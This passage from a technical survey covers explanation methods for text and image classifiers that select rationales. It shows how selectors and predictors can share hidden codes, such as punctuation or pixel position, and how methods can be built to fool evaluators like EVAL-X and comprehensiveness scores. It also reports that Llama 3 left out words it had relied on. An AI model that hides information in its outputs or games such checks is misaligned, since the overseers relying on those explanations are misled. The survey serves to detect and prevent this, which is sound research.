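Two papers from 2024 define the same fault more generally. In one of them, *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call an explanation "encoding" if knowing that the selector chose these words changes the probability of the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. In the full-stop example, this knowledge changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The paper's own example is a method that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when a cold is more likely.

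In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, selectors trained on handwritten digits picked one black background pixel per image, and that pixel predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy. Because all of these pixels are black, only their position can have identified the digit.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) require a selector to avoid this fault and also to reveal nothing about the unselected features through its selection. They show that a selector does both exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. The selector in the full-stop example breaks this rule because whether it keeps the full stop depends on the rest of the review.

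To test existing methods, they generated ten independent binary features with the label

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)².

Because they knew the whole distribution, they could closely approximate how well any given number of features could predict the label without leakage. All four existing methods beat that limit, and one predicted the label perfectly from two features, which is impossible unless the choice of features carries information. This is much better evidence that selectors create correlations in clean data than the random fragments are.

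But their rule is hard to follow with text. Under it, if a selector may keep only one feature and the features can take any combination of values, the choice cannot depend on the input. Oosterhuis and colleagues built a selector that works in steps and bases each choice only on the features it has already selected, so its first choice does not depend on the input. On new data from six synthetic tasks, it predicted as well as or better than the leaking methods, which they think overfit more easily. They also tested it on small images. In a beer review, the sentence about aroma can be almost anywhere, and a selector that starts without any of the text might need many steps to find it. A2I lets the selector process the whole review and changes what the predictor learns instead.

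### The attacker and the 50/50 instruction

The attacker has the same structure as the selector and receives the same text. For two classes, training works as follows:

1. The selector and the predictor minimize RNP's usual loss.
2. The attacker selects its own words, Z_A, and minimizes −E[log P̂(1−Y|Z_A)]. This rewards it when the predictor gives the wrong label.
3. The predictor also minimizes −E[½ log P̂(1|Z_A) + ½ log P̂(0|Z_A)], which is lowest when it gives each class a probability of 50%. This instruction trains only the predictor.

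With more than two classes, the attacker is trained to select words that the predictor assigns to a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor learns to give all classes equal probability for those words. The attacker has a length limit but no penalty for scattered selections, because Liu and colleagues expect meaningless patterns to be scattered.

If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and flip the prediction. The instruction then weakens the association between full stops and positive reviews. If the selector has instead found praise that never occurs in negative reviews, the attacker cannot select the same praise from a negative review.

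CAR's opposing selector copies signals from the other class in much the same way. But CAR's selectors receive the true label, whereas A2I uses the label only in its losses. A2I also keeps an ordinary predictor, so it can label a new review.

### Why genuine praise keeps a probability of at least 0.75

Negative reviews often contain some praise, which the attacker can select. Liu and colleagues show that even then, the instruction doesn't teach the predictor to ignore praise altogether. Their main assumption is that a positive cue is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

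Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain the cue and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. The classes are balanced. The selector shows the cue in every positive review that has it, and the attacker shows it in every negative review that has it. If p is the predictor's probability of "positive" for this cue, its loss is proportional to

−P₁ log p − P₂ · ½ [log p + log(1 − p)].

The total weight on log p is P₁ + P₂/2, and the weight on log(1 − p) is P₂/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

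p = (P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂) = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

When P₁ and P₂ are equal, p is 0.75. When the cue is more common in positive reviews, p is higher.

The same formula is less reassuring when applied to meaningless words. In the earlier example, a comma appears in 95% of the reviews in each class, while "great" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The table gives the best probability of "positive" for each word when the selector shows it only in positive reviews and any opponent shows it in as many negative reviews as possible.

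| Word | RNP | CAR | A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "great" | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In RNP, the comma and "great" are equally good signals. In A2I, "great" is better, with a loss of 0.08 bits against 0.42 for the comma, but the comma still works. As long as the selector keeps using a code like the comma, the 50/50 target doesn't bring the prediction for it down to 50%. The target only makes the loss lower for real evidence than for the code. That advantage disappears if every negative review also contains praise, because praise then gets a predicted probability of 0.75 too.

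Even so, A2I can act on codes that several earlier repairs miss. If the selector keeps praise in positive reviews and a lone hyphen in negative ones, the attacker can select hyphens from positive reviews, which makes real criticism a better signal of a negative review than the hyphen. If the selector keeps the right sentence but adds a comma to signal "positive", the attacker can select a comma with criticism. The predictor then needs both the sentence and the comma to be confident.

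All this depends on the attacker finding the code. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable attacker exists if it can make any selection, but a real attacker has to learn what to select while the predictor keeps changing.

They also expect real cues to do better in practice than the bound suggests, because praise in a negative review is often weaker or about something else. If a reviewer likes a beer's appearance but dislikes its taste, the attacker may select the complaint about taste. The predictor then learns to treat such complaints as neutral, which helps it focus on appearance. This benefit is smaller when taste and appearance ratings are correlated, since complaints about taste are then more common in reviews with a low appearance score.

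### How often the attack succeeds

The attack success rate is the share of reviews in which the attacker's selection makes the predictor give the wrong label. Liu and colleagues measured it on the three beer aspects by training an attacker alongside RNP, first without the instruction and then with it (A2I). They describe the rate against RNP as remarkably high and put the rate against A2I at around 50%. They charted the rates for selections of 10%, 20% and 30% of the words.

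The high success rate of the attack doesn't prove, as they claim, that RNP's predictor had learned trivial patterns, because an attacker can also succeed with real evidence. A positive review of a beer's aroma may include a complaint about its palate, and a predictor that has learned to recognize complaints could well answer "negative". Attacking a predictor trained only on the annotators' words would show how often attacks succeed without trivial patterns to exploit. Comparing the attacker's selections with the annotated passages would also help.

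The 50% rate after the instruction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the instruction trains the predictor to produce this result on the attacker's selections. The rate shows that the training worked against this attacker. A new attacker trained from scratch against the finished predictor would be a harder test.

### Gains on reviews

The table gives rationale F1 for RNP and FR (which has a shared encoder), each with and without A2I. It also includes Storek and colleagues' noise injection, which replaces some of the selected words.

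| Dataset | Share selected | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I | Noise injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 10% | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| Beer, appearance | 20% | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Beer, appearance | 30% | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
| Beer, aroma | 10% | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 59.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 20% | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 67.5 |
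| Beer, aroma | 30% | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |
| Beer, palate | 10% | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 46.2 |
| Beer, palate | 20% | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| Beer, palate | 30% | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 | 32.2 |
| Hotel, location | 10% | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 49.2 |
| Hotel, service | 10% | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 10% | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 37.2 |

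A2I raised F1 in every row, by an average of 5.2 points for RNP and 2.5 for FR. On appearance with 10% selected, RNP's F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and its accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. Precision rose from 69.3% to 78.3%, so the F1 gain did not come only from selecting slightly more words.

All the text experiments use one random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that 12 settings under the same seed are enough to rule out luck. Gains in every setting make it unlikely that A2I has no effect, but one run per setting isn't enough to establish the size of any one gain. The beer results at three lengths come from the same three datasets, so they are not nine independent tests.

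The study of cross-entropy that introduced VER re-ran A2I five times per dataset, with about 15% of the words selected. A2I beat RNP by 0.3 to 4.6 points, and by only 1.5 on average. The largest gain in the table, 13.6 points on hotel service, looks especially doubtful because Liu and colleagues copied RNP's hotel scores from the 2022 FR paper, and A2I's lead on service was only 0.3 points in the five-run study. A2I probably does improve the rationales, but by less than the single-seed results suggest.

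### Graphs and a language model

A2I also works on inputs other than text. Liu and colleagues tested it on two collections of artificial graphs, BA2Motifs and GOODMotif. In both, a small pattern of connected nodes determines the class, and the selector has to find those nodes. The results are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | RNP | RNP + A2I | FR | FR + A2I |
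|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 36.4 (3.8) | 40.0 (2.5) | 39.6 (5.2) | 42.3 (3.0) |
| GOODMotif | 43.2 (3.6) | 44.6 (2.5) | 44.3 (3.6) | 46.1 (3.9) |

A2I leads in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 3.6 points, but in each one at least one of the two standard deviations is larger than the lead. The graphs add some support for A2I but are not conclusive.

The last comparison is with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gave it two labeled reviews with rationales as examples in one test and fine-tuned it on the labels alone in another. The table compares its rationale F1 with that of FR + A2I with about 10% of the words selected.

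| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The small networks had the best score on three of the six datasets. The comparison isn't very controlled, though. Liu and colleagues didn't limit how much text Llama could quote, because language models count words badly. They also left out Llama's accuracy, because about half of the fine-tuned model's answers on some hotel data contained no clear label.

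Some of Llama's low scores on beer probably come from ignoring the aspect it was asked about. In one example, the task was to explain the verdict on appearance, but Llama quoted praise for the flavor, aftertaste and beer overall. Current language models are far more capable than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a language model could do the task today. A quotation from a language model also lacks RNP's guarantee of exclusion, because the model processes the whole review before it answers.

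### What the reruns say about earlier repairs

Liu and colleagues ran RNP, FR and noise injection on the beer reviews with the same code base and seed, so their table is a useful check on the earlier papers. FR had a higher F1 than RNP in seven of the nine beer settings. But its average lead was 3.4 points, and most of that came from aroma with 20% of words selected, where FR scored 69.4 and RNP 49.8. On palate, also at 20%, FR scored 51.7 and RNP 58.8, so the shared encoder seems to have lowered the score there.

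RNP's score of 49.8 on aroma looks like an unlucky run. When RNP selected twice as many words, its recall rose only from 52.4% to 58.1%, so nearly all the additional words were outside the annotated passages. Other papers report scores between about 58 and 66 for RNP on aroma, usually with slightly fewer words. If the low score is due to the random seed, much of FR's advantage in this table is too.

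FR's advantage almost disappears with short selections. In the reruns with 10% selected, it leads RNP by 0.5 points on aroma and 1.5 on palate, far less than in the 2022 paper, which used copied scores for RNP. On palate, FR's score hardly changed while RNP's rose by 11.2 points, so the original gap came mostly from a weak baseline.

Noise injection beat RNP in only four of the nine beer settings. It helped on appearance at every length but lowered F1 on palate by 9 to 13 points. The five-run study instead found a small gain on palate, so this method's results also vary a good deal between experiments.

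### The drop with BERT

In their experiments with a pretrained encoder, Liu and colleagues followed the set-up of *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) and copied its scores for RNP, A2R and CR. CR, Zhang and colleagues' own method, changes the mask value of individual selected words during training to check whether each word matters to the prediction. All models select about 10% of the words.

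| Model with BERT | F1, appearance | F1, aroma | F1, palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| CR | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| FR | 26.4 | 34.8 | 30.9 |
| FR + A2I | 33.6 | 40.5 | 33.3 |

With small recurrent networks, RNP and FR scored 48.8 and 50.8 on appearance at this length. With BERT, they scored only 20.0 and 26.4, so sharing an encoder gives little protection here. FR + A2I does best on all three aspects, but its appearance score also drops, from 57.7 with the small network to 33.6.

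In Zhang and colleagues' own runs on appearance, RNP classified 91.0% of the reviews correctly and FR 94.5%, with rationale F1 scores of 20.0 and 23.7. One would expect a code to produce high accuracy with poor rationales. But besides switching to BERT, Zhang and colleagues left out the penalty for fragmented selections, which could lower F1 even without a code, because annotators mark whole phrases.

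Training settings also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that FR selected much better words with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs. Liu and colleagues cited this finding in their 2023 paper on D-separation and asked researchers to test claims on small models until someone explains the sensitivity. DR's much higher scores with BERT support this caution, because they came mainly from a slower predictor.

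## Testing a selector with a predictor it did not train with

High accuracy with a low rationale F1, as in the BERT experiments, doesn't prove that the selector and the predictor share a code. A more direct test, which needs no human annotations, is to give the selected words to a predictor that never trained with the selector. That predictor can't have learned the code, so its accuracy drops if the words themselves carry little information about the label.

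### Labels in the choice of pixels

*Have We Learned to Explain?* applies this idea to L2X and INVASE. Both methods train a selector and a predictor together, much as RNP does, but they work on any kind of data. L2X keeps a fixed number of features, while INVASE penalizes each one it keeps, so the number can vary.

L2X produced the selector that signaled handwritten digits through the position of one pixel, with 96.0% accuracy. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so keeping one pixel allows 784 different messages, and ten are enough to identify the digit. Keeping two pixels allows 306,936 messages, enough to encode the selector's confidence as well.

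Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter, which the paper calls a control flow feature. In its constructed example, each input has eleven random numbers. If x₁₁ is negative, the label depends on x₁ and x₂, and otherwise it depends on x₃ to x₆. A good explanation would always include x₁₁. But the selector can keep only x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative and only x₃ to x₆ otherwise, and the predictor can then infer the sign of x₁₁ from which features it receives. Any penalty on the number of selected features favors leaving x₁₁ out.

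In the medical version, patients with chest pain have a blood test for troponin. An abnormal level is a sign of heart injury and makes a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector could show the doctor the scan but not the blood test that made it relevant.

The jointly trained models selected x₁₁ in only 24% to 62% of cases on three artificial datasets of this kind, although x₁₁ mattered in every case.

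### Training on random masks

The paper's evaluator, EVAL-X, works as follows:

1. For each training example, keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of its value or the label.
2. Train a predictor to give the label from the features that remain.
3. Give this predictor the features that the selector chose, and compare its accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor.

If R is the random mask, the training loss is −E[log q(Y | X × R)]. Because R is independent of both the input and the label, an ideal predictor learns the true probability of the label given only the values of the features it receives. For example, random masks keep a full stop equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the predictor gives each label a probability of 50% when it receives only a full stop.

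Training a new predictor on the selector's choices would not work, because the new predictor would learn the code too. EVAL-X was also trained on partial inputs, unlike a frozen classifier trained only on full inputs.

REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor trains only on random masks, so it can't adapt to a code in the selector's choices. The selector learns to find a few features from which this predictor gives the right label.

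### Claimed accuracy and independent accuracy

The table gives accuracy on the handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's gradient method but trains the selector and the predictor together. A classifier that receives the whole image scores 97.8%.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
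| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixels L2X selects are almost useless to a predictor that has not learned the selector's code, since its accuracy is close to the rate for guessing among ten digits, about 10%. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it suggests that joint training, not the gradient method, causes the gap.

The researchers also used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Every method reached at least 73% accuracy with its own predictor. With EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0%, which is close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X averaged 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

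REAL-X also lost seven points on the digits, which a jointly learned code can't explain. Its selector was trained with one predictor and tested with EVAL-X, a different predictor trained in the same way. The selector probably learned to exploit some of the first predictor's mistakes.

EVAL-X was much less sensitive to missing control flow features. On the artificial dataset described above, L2X left out x₁₁ about three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was 67.1% with its own predictor and 68.4% with EVAL-X. A small gap between the two accuracies therefore doesn't show that the selection is complete.

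### Short selections and selectors that target the evaluator

EVAL-X's random masks are a poor match for short rationales. If each word is kept with probability ½, a 145-word beer review has about 72 words left, and rarely fewer than 55. A selector that keeps 10% passes on about 14. The evaluator would then be scoring selections far shorter than any it trained on, and a low score might only reflect its lack of training on short inputs. EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but this check is feasible only when there are few features. For reviews, it would make sense to draw a different keeping rate for each text.

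A selector can also be designed to score well with the evaluator. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) labelled film reviews with an ordinary classifier, then kept the words in each review that were most typical of its assigned label in the training data. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. Given only the kept words, EVAL-X was right 61.5% of the time with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100. Under their rule, a drop in accuracy of more than 10% reveals a code, so the method goes undetected when it keeps ten or more words.

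One method trains four copies of the evaluator, EVAL-X, and selects a single word that most of the copies associate with the predicted label. Given that word, a separate evaluator was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the method's own predictions. Keeping one evaluator secret therefore gives little protection, because EVAL-X is easy to copy.

Hsia and colleagues call any selection made only from the predicted label an encoding. But EVAL-X tests whether the selected words predict the label, not whether they explain the classifier's decision. If the word "great" in a review predicts a positive label, EVAL-X is right to treat it as evidence, though it can't detect that the classifier based its decision on another word.

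### When the selection says more than the words

Puli and colleagues define encoding in a way that also covers real evidence. Let v be a set of positions in the text and a the words at those positions. Let E_v be 1 if the selector keeps exactly those positions, and 0 otherwise. The selector encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(Y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v = a).

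The right-hand side covers every text with those words in those positions, while the left-hand side covers only the texts in which the selector kept them.

One of their experiments uses short reviews that give one adjective for the writer's day and another for the movie, then end with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Suppose that both endings are equally common, each adjective is favorable half of the time, and the label agrees with the adjective that applies to the movie 90% of the time. The 90% figure comes from a simpler version of the example with three binary variables. The selector processes the ending but keeps only the adjective that applies to the movie.

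In half of the reviews with a favorable first adjective, the adjective describes the movie, and 90% of these reviews are positive. In the other half it describes the day, and 50% are positive. The probability of a positive label given a favorable first adjective is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But if the selector kept the first adjective, that adjective must describe the movie, so the probability is 0.9. The difference comes from the ending, which the selector never shows to the reader.

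An ideal evaluator would score three possible selections as follows.

| Selection | Evaluator's loss, bits | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The adjective for the movie, without the ending | 0.64 | 90% |
| Always the first adjective | 0.88 | 70% |
| The adjective for the movie and the ending | 0.47 | 90% |

A predictor trained with the encoding selector would have a loss of 0.47 bits and an accuracy of 90%. The independent evaluator has the same accuracy but a higher loss, because it assigns lower probabilities to its answers. This is probably why L2X could omit x₁₁ without losing accuracy under EVAL-X. Comparing losses would be a more sensitive test than comparing accuracies.

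Complement accuracy misses the problem altogether. The unselected adjective and the ending say nothing about the label, so the encoding selection gets a perfect score. Puli and colleagues prove this for two tests of leftover features, ROAR and FRESH. (Jain and colleagues' method of the latter name trains its predictor on the selected words, not on the leftovers.)

Puli and colleagues also prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This guarantee fails if the selector may keep only one word, because the encoding selection then has the lowest loss. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of the same kind, so it can also learn to encode. When limited to one feature in simulated data, it made the encoding selection for at least 80% of the inputs. In another experiment, each image contained two pictures of cats or dogs, and a color determined which picture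 gave the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch of the image, made the encoding selection every time.

### Adding a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(E_v; Y | x_v)

The last term is the information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the selected words are known. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. In the movie example it is 0.15 bits. With the paper's setting of α = 20, the score falls from −0.64 to about −3.6 bits. A selection that doesn't encode can't score below −1 here, since −1 is the score for guessing the label without any words.

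In the experiment with cats and dogs, the leftover test gave the encoding choice the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked it above a fixed patch, which can't encode anything, while STRIPE-X ranked it below the patch.

They also tested Llama 3 on the movie reviews. The prompt asked it to predict the sentiment and select the important words, including every word it had based the selection on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the right adjective but left out the ending. STRIPE-X flagged these explanations as encoding, with a score of −2.78 against a threshold of −0.69 (in nats, where one bit is 0.69).

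The score is harder to use on ordinary reviews. Estimating the penalty requires a classifier that predicts when the selector will make a particular selection, so that selection has to occur many times. The experiments with Llama used only the five most common selections. On long beer reviews, a selector that keeps 20 words may never make the same selection twice. The large α also magnifies errors in the penalty, so an error of 0.05 bits changes the score by a whole bit.

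### Filling the gaps with random values

REAL-X gives up joint training, which Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, consider too high a price. A predictor that trains on random masks has to cope with every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. They train both networks together but prevent the predictor from easily telling which features the selector dropped. The predictor receives

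z_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̂_i,

where the mask value m_i can be anything from 0 to 1, and x̂_i is a random value of the same feature taken from the dataset. A dropped feature is therefore replaced with an ordinary-looking value instead of a zero.

Their example is a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the selector replaces the temperature with zero on every warm day, the predictor can identify warm days from the zero alone. If the selector uses a random temperature instead, the predictor would have to detect an unlikely combination, such as a low temperature with high sales of iced tea. Ellinson and colleagues report no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features.

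Text is a harder case, because a random word in a sentence is often easy to spot, especially for a pretrained language model. Also, even when random values hide the mask, they don't hide a biased choice of what to keep. For example, suppose that two coin flips are unrelated to the label and that the selector may keep one. It keeps heads if it can when the label is positive, and tails if it can when the label is negative. A new flip replaces the other coin. Two heads then occur 37.5% of the time for positive labels and 12.5% for negative ones. A predictor that counts heads can be right 62.5% of the time, although the original coins would give it only 50%.

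Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. Puli and colleagues' results contradict this for selections of a single feature.

### Can a faithful rationale mislead?

These tests measure whether the selected words predict the label, but readers usually want to know more. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a rationale is faithful to the predictor in the narrow sense that the predictor received no other input. They argue that readers also attribute a purpose to the selection. A reader may take it for a summary made before any decision, or for evidence chosen to support a decision already made.

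RNP doesn't guarantee that the selected words are a neutral summary or that they were chosen to support a decision. The selector may have inferred the label before choosing the words, in which case they aren't a neutral summary. If the selector works as intended, it chooses the words before the decision is made, so they aren't evidence gathered to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "aligned" when the process behind it matches what readers assume.

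They illustrate the difference with two invented models that both predict "positive" for a long, mixed review of a book holder. One selects only the word "nice", and the other selects a summary of the main points. A customer who wants to argue that the product's sturdiness should have mattered can learn something from the summary, but the word "nice" doesn't show what the selector took into account.

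Training the networks separately reduces the problem but may not remove it. Jacovi and Goldberg tested how well a model's decision could be predicted from its mask alone. FRESH's masks revealed less about the decision than RNP's on film reviews (54.2% against 69.1%) and news stories (35.4% against 41.4%), but more on the clinical trials (38.9% against 33.5%).

Jacovi and Goldberg propose an alternative called "predict-select-verify". A predictor first labels the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same predictor gives the same label, and a final step checks that it does. The selection can't have caused the original label, so readers can safely treat it as supporting evidence. But because the predictor has read every word, the method can't guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on that label.

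They combine this method with a comparison between two labels. In one example, a model labeled a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. It chose the right label when given only the body of the story, but adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the error. A developer could use this result to look for the cause, even though the method doesn't list everything that influenced the decision.

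### Is the selector itself a black box?

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, go further and doubt that selecting words makes a model interpretable at all. They imagine a classifier that labels the full text, a selector that then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match the label, and a second predictor that recovers the label from those words. One network can learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together. The result looks like an ordinary rationale model with sensible rationales, but a network that nobody understands makes the real decision.

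They conclude that a rationale is an explanation only if people can understand how the selector chose it. Otherwise, it is like the internal features of an image classifier, which also summarize the input but nobody accepts as an explanation on their own.

To test how well people can understand selectors, researchers trained RNP and HardKuma on sentences from film reviews. They then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "slice" for "piece". People judged that 91 of 100 checked replacements preserved the sentiment. Even when the model's prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 22.6% of cases for RNP and 33.5% for HardKuma. For HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

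Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They were right 45 times out of 80, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The instability is a weaker argument than the imagined classifier. Most of the changes involved only one word, and if a sentence contains several words that support the label equally well, a selector can switch between them without using a code. The student test shows that the selectors were hard to predict from ten examples, but that is a demanding standard for any neural network.

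*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes evidence about a model from someone's interpretation of it, and applies Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of alignment only to the interpretation. Defenders of rationales can therefore make the narrower claim that a rationale is accurate evidence about what the predictor received, and that the mistake is to treat it as an account of the whole model. Dai and Goebel offer a similar defense, valuing a rationale for exposing what a model has learned, even if that is a bad cue. This answers the charge that rationales are false, but a rationale consisting only of a full stop still doesn't help a doctor or a customer.

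The two critiques also disagree about the remedy. Zheng and colleagues want the model to collect evidence neutrally, by selecting words before it makes a prediction. They object that predict-select-verify runs a classifier on masked text, which may make its predictions arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly avoid this problem by including randomly masked texts when they fine-tune their predictor, much as EVAL-X does.

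Zheng and colleagues prove that the architecture doesn't guarantee an explanation. The strongest reply is an experimental comparison of BASE-X and REAL-X. Nobody fully understands the selector in either model, but on the digits their selections differ greatly in how well an independent evaluator can predict the label from them. How a model was trained therefore matters, and outside tests can measure some of the difference without examining how the selector works.

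### What sufficiency measures

The comprehensiveness score measures how much a model's confidence drops without the rationale. It is often used with sufficiency, which compares the model's confidence in a label on the full text with its confidence on the rationale alone.

Hsia and colleagues raised both scores without improving any explanation. They added a detector that classifies each input as a full text, a rationale or a text without its rationale. The model behaves as before on full texts, but it assigns the original label full confidence when given a rationale and zero confidence when given the leftover words. With randomly chosen rationales on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best ordinary method. This works because fragments look different from full texts, so a model can treat them differently.

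Even without manipulation, the scores are hard to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) studied rationales marked by people in six text datasets, using four language models of similar size. Confidence was generally higher on the full text than on the rationale alone with BERT, but generally lower with ModernBERT, although the rationales were the same.

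They had expected that a model would easily identify highly sufficient rationales and would classify better when trained with them, but neither happened. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how much the surrounding words help or disturb the model. A good score can therefore mean that the rest of the sentence was distracting, not that the rationale was especially informative.

For graph networks, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) combines sufficiency with a measure of how much the prediction changes when the explanation is altered. It proves that on some tasks, explanations it calls trivial can score zero on the combined measure, so a low score doesn't show that the selector and predictor are communicating through a code.

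### What each test misses

The table compares the main tests on four cases. In the first two, the predictor relies on a punctuation mark as a code. In the third, the selector uses words that it doesn't show, as with the endings of the movie reviews. In the fourth, the selector chooses praise for a beer's taste to predict its smell score.

| Test | Lone full stop | Right sentence plus a comma | Evidence chosen using hidden words | Evidence about the wrong aspect |
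|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human annotations | Detects | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Complement accuracy | Detects | Misses | Can miss | Often detects |
| Accuracy under EVAL-X | Detects | Usually misses | Can miss | Misses |
| Attack on the predictor | Detects if the attacker finds the mark | Can detect | Can detect | Can detect |

Human overlap is the only one of these tests that checks directly whether the words concern the right subject. Lei and colleagues warned that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous, and annotations aren't always available. Jethani and colleagues give the example of networks that predict diabetes from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can't mark the parts of the signal that reveal the disease because they don't yet know which ones do. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a model trained to produce plausible highlights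 may learn to persuade its users even when it is wrong.

EVAL-X has the opposite weakness. It counts praise for the taste as evidence about the smell, because the two are correlated in the data. Using it with human annotations would distinguish two causes of a low F1. If the evaluator predicts well from selected words outside the annotations, those words are probably real but unexpected evidence. If only the original predictor does well, the selection more likely encodes the label, provided the evaluator was trained on selections of the same length.

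An attack is the most sensitive of the four tests, but it also produces more false alarms, because a high success rate can come from real complaints in a positive review.

Only an attack is likely to catch a selector that picks the right sentence with an added comma. A developer who suspects the comma can replace it with a full stop, leave the sentence unchanged and check whether the original predictor changes its answer. A changed answer would be direct evidence of a code, but the developer has to guess which mark carries it, which an attacker can search for.
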